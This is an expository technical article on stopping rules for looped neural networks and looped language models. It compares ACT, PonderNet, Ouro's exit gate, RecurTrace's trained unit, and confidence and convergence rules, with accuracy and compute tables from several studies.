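*Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) points out that the ponder cost also has jumps. Suppose every output after the first is 1/3. If the first is slightly below 1/3, the network needs four loops and the cost is about 4. If it is slightly above, the network needs three loops and the cost is about 3.33. Gradient descent follows the local slope, which doesn't show that a jump is nearby.

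PonderNet replaces the cost with a penalty that grows as the network's distribution of stopping times moves away from a preferred distribution, called the prior. The prior has the same chance of stopping at every loop. If that chance is 0.2, the preferred average is five loops. The designer chooses this average rather than estimating it from the data.

The Ouro language models, which can run up to four loops, use a uniform prior that gives each loop the same chance of being the stopping point. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced them, explains that without this prior the exit gate (Ouro's halting unit) can end up always using the maximum number of loops. As the gate shifts weight to the late loops, they get more training and their losses fall further, which draws still more weight to them.

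A model can learn to stop too early if the penalty for further loops outweighs their benefit. *RecurTrace* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) added ACT and PonderNet halting units to a looped language model and trained only those units. Each method was tested with three penalty strengths, and all six versions stopped after one loop. More loops helped on few questions, so the penalty outweighed the benefit. Wang and colleagues add that this doesn't refute either method when the whole network is trained together with its halting unit.

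A gate that avoids collapse may still not respond to difficulty. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) reports that the released Ouro models mostly exit at loop 2 or 3, depending on the threshold, and that most tokens exit at about the same loop as their neighbours. The paper attributes this to the prior, which pulls every token towards the same distribution of stopping times, and concludes that these results undermine the claim that Ouro adjusts its computation to difficulty.

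### What the training labels measure

With answers-only data, researchers can check a network's answer after every loop. Suppose a looped network gives these answers on the earlier task of halving a number until it is odd:

| Input | Right answer | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 48 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A unit that learns to predict whether the current answer is right should stop after loop 2 on the input 40 and continue on 48. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, two small networks that repeatedly refine an answer, have units of this kind. A unit could instead learn to predict whether the answer will change again. This unit should stop after loop 2 on both inputs, even though 6 is the wrong answer for 48. Researchers can make its training labels without knowing the right answers.

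RecurTrace uses a third label, which is "continue" only if some later loop, up to the sixteenth, lowers the loss by more than a small margin. This avoids running extra loops on questions that the network will never get right.

All three labels describe the learner's own answers, not the number of steps in the original process, so they can't teach a unit to recognise when that process ends. Once the network is in use, the unit has no correct answer to check against, so it must estimate from the state alone.

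When a network controls a robot or moves through a maze, there may be no right answer to check its output against, even in training. In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) trained such networks by reinforcement learning, rewarding good results and penalizing each refinement step before an action. In theory, varying the number of steps can greatly reduce computation. If one decision in ten needs eight steps and the others need one, an ideal rule averages 1.7 steps per decision.

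Across twelve tasks, their networks took an average of 3.3 steps out of a maximum of eight. Compared with the best fixed number of steps for each task, they earned more reward on seven tasks, the same on one and less on four. On two of those four, always taking a single step did better.

### Accuracy lost through extra loops

The RecurTrace experiments show how much the number of loops can matter. Wang and colleagues took Qwen3-1.7B, an existing language model, kept its parameters fixed and repeated three of its middle layers. They added a small memory that lets each loop read the states of up to three earlier loops, and trained the new parts with between one and eight loops. The main test used 2,400 questions from MathQA, a set of maths problems, which the model had to answer without writing any steps:

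| Stopping rule | Average loops | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 loop | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| Always 2 loops | 2.00 | 54.7% |
| Always 8 loops | 8.00 | 53.6% |
| Always 16 loops | 16.00 | 47.5% |
| ACT or PonderNet unit | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| Untrained confidence rule | 5.63 | 54.1% |
| Unit trained on whether the answer is wrong | 2.12 | 55.7% |
| RecurTrace's unit | 2.04 | 56.9% |

Sixteen loops gave worse results than one. Sixteen is outside the training range, but even eight loops, which is within it, gave slightly worse results than two. Earlier looped maze networks also lost correct answers when they ran too long. Waiting for certainty before stopping can therefore reduce accuracy as well as waste time.

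RecurTrace's advantage over a fixed two loops comes from very few questions. The researchers required at least two loops, and on average 97.3% of the 2,400 questions stopped there. Of the 65 that went further, 56 changed from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. Without the required minimum, the unit that decides when to stop ended most questions after one loop. Setting the minimum added 4.8 points of accuracy over a single loop, and the unit's own decisions added a further 2.2.

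Picking the best number of loops for each question with hindsight would give 61.0% accuracy. The model got 151 questions wrong after two loops but right after some other number of loops, and the unit found about a third of these right answers.

It beats the unit trained on wrong answers by only 1.2 points, but both units had the same design and training, so the difference in labels is the likely cause. A wrong answer can mean either that more loops would help or that the question is too hard.

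### Stopping when predictions settle

Confidence rules stop the network when the probability of its top answer is high enough, or far enough above that of the second most probable answer. Convergence rules stop it when its internal state or predicted probabilities barely change from one loop to the next. They need no training, but someone has to set the threshold.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of change between two sets of probabilities, and it is zero when they are identical. With two possible answers, moving the probability of one from 60% to 70% gives a divergence of about 0.02, while moving it from 69% to 70% gives about 0.0002. The looped language model of Geiping and colleagues can stop when the divergence falls below 0.0005, so it would stop in the second case but not in the first. The theory of contractions implies that a small change like this doesn't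 prove that the network is near a fixed point.

Popescu and colleagues compared such rules with trained gates on their small looped transformers for arithmetic modulo 23, which ran for up to six loops. Some of these networks learned together with a gate. Others had no gate, and the loss gave each loop a fixed weight, with 0.3 for the first loop, 0.21 for the second and so on. For the networks without a gate, the researchers chose a confidence threshold after training. The average number of loops needed, over three training runs, was:

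| Training and stopping rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, same number of loops for every input | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Fixed weights, lead over the runner-up | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Simple trained gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Larger trained gate | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |

Popescu and colleagues tested whether the gates did worse because they made poor decisions or because training with them made the network worse. They froze the finished networks and trained new gates on them. The new gates worked well on a network trained with fixed loss weights but brought no improvement on one that had been trained with a gate, so the problem lay mainly in the network's intermediate answers. Joint training weights each loop's loss by the probability that the gate stops there, so loops where it rarely stops get little training.

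On the much larger Ouro models, which the researchers could not retrain, the gap almost disappeared. They compared the best untrained rule with Ouro's gate on two models and six benchmarks. Of the twelve comparisons, the rule was more accurate in five and used fewer loops in seven, but did both in only three. Many of the differences were small and came from single runs.

A settled prediction can also mislead. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that strong added noise made Ouro models more certain at every loop than they were without noise, and made them settle on their top token earlier. This suggests that confidence can rise for reasons unrelated to progress on the question.

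### How the threshold changes the winner

Every stopping rule trades accuracy for speed, so a comparison depends on where researchers set each rule's threshold. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, Pagadala (2026) compared two rules on the smaller Ouro model, with its parameters frozen and a maximum of four loops. One rule used Ouro's own gate, and the other used a new unit trained to predict whether the answer would change again. Pagadala fixed the main comparison in advance and ran it once, on 4,750 multiple-choice questions reserved for it.

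For each method, Pagadala chose the threshold that saved the most loops on development questions while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy compared with running all four loops. With these thresholds, Ouro's gate saved 35.9% of the loops on the test questions, and the new unit saved 33.7%. A stricter rule accounted for sampling error by requiring a statistical upper estimate of the accuracy loss to stay within one point. Under that rule, the new unit saved more loops than the gate, 23.9% against 18.6%.

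The gate's win under the looser rule is weak evidence, because the chosen thresholds broke the one-point limit on the test questions in five of six cases. The new unit's win also has a weakness, since its thresholds reduced accuracy more on average (0.39 points against 0.08).

An untrained rule based on the KL divergence between successive loops saved 23.8%, practically the same as the trained unit. Pagadala doesn't claim the two are equivalent, but the experiment gives no reason to train a unit for this task.

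The trained unit did badly on one unfamiliar benchmark, Social IQa, where it stopped after two loops on 1,785 of 1,930 questions and lost 3.26 points of accuracy. Ouro's gate stayed within the limit there only because it hardly ever stopped early, so it saved just 2.8% of the loops.

### Stopping on longer inputs

A stopping rule learned on short examples may fail on longer ones, and learning it can also damage the rest of the computation. Benjamin Newman and colleagues showed this for end tokens in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020). On three tasks, they trained networks that differed only in whether they learned to predict the end token. In testing, they made every network produce output of the correct length. The networks that had learned to predict the end token consistently did worse on sequences longer than those in training.

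The test supplied the length, so stopping too early can't explain the difference. Newman and colleagues found that the states of networks trained with the end token tracked the length of the output so far, in a way that broke down beyond the training lengths. The other networks' states did not show this pattern.

Adding a fixed amount to the state of Dräger's state space models made them write five copies, one more than they had seen in training, but the same method failed at six.

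*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) compared two ways to train a halting unit on binary addition. A PonderNet-style unit often ended up stopping at nearly the same loop every time, and its results depended on the order of the training data. A unit trained by reinforcement learning was more accurate on inputs outside the training range and varied less between runs. The paper attributes the difference to PonderNet's loss, which trains a loop more strongly the more often the unit stops there.

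Confidence rules may adapt more easily. Popescu and colleagues found that their arithmetic networks stayed uncertain for more loops on expressions harder than those in training, so a rule that stops only when the network is confident would run them for longer. But more loops aren't always enough. Wang and colleagues trained RecurTrace on arithmetic problems of at most eight steps, then tested it on problems of 10 to 16 steps, running one loop per step. It got about half of them right.

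### Completion, correctness and saved computation

No stopping rule tested here detects when a hidden process ends if the training data leave that process out. For example, one of Popescu and colleagues' arithmetic networks answered every test expression correctly after an average of 1.26 loops, although the expressions had up to ten operations. The network stopped when its own answer was ready, which has little to do with when a step-by-step calculation would have finished.

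Trained units can partly predict whether an answer will hold or improve, but they are far from reliable. One measure is how often a unit gives a higher score to a random case where the prediction should be yes than to a random case where it should be no. Guessing gives 50%. Pagadala's unit reached 69% at predicting that an answer would not change again, and Ouro's gate reached 60%. RecurTrace's unit, which predicts whether another loop will help, reached 76% after the first loop and 64% after the eighth.

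The strongest evidence is that stopping rules save computation, although they reduce running time by less than they reduce the number of loops. The arithmetic network ran only 1.36 times as fast with 1.26 loops instead of six, because other parts of the program also take time. Stopping when the internal state no longer changed took 5.8 loops, and the extra checking made the network slower than with no rule.

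Popescu and colleagues estimate that stopping at the gate's signal makes Ouro-1.4B 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast. The largest speedup came on a set of school science questions, where accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.4%. Ouro's released code doesn't provide this speedup because, as Pagadala points out, it always runs all four loops and only then uses the gate to choose which loop's answer to read.
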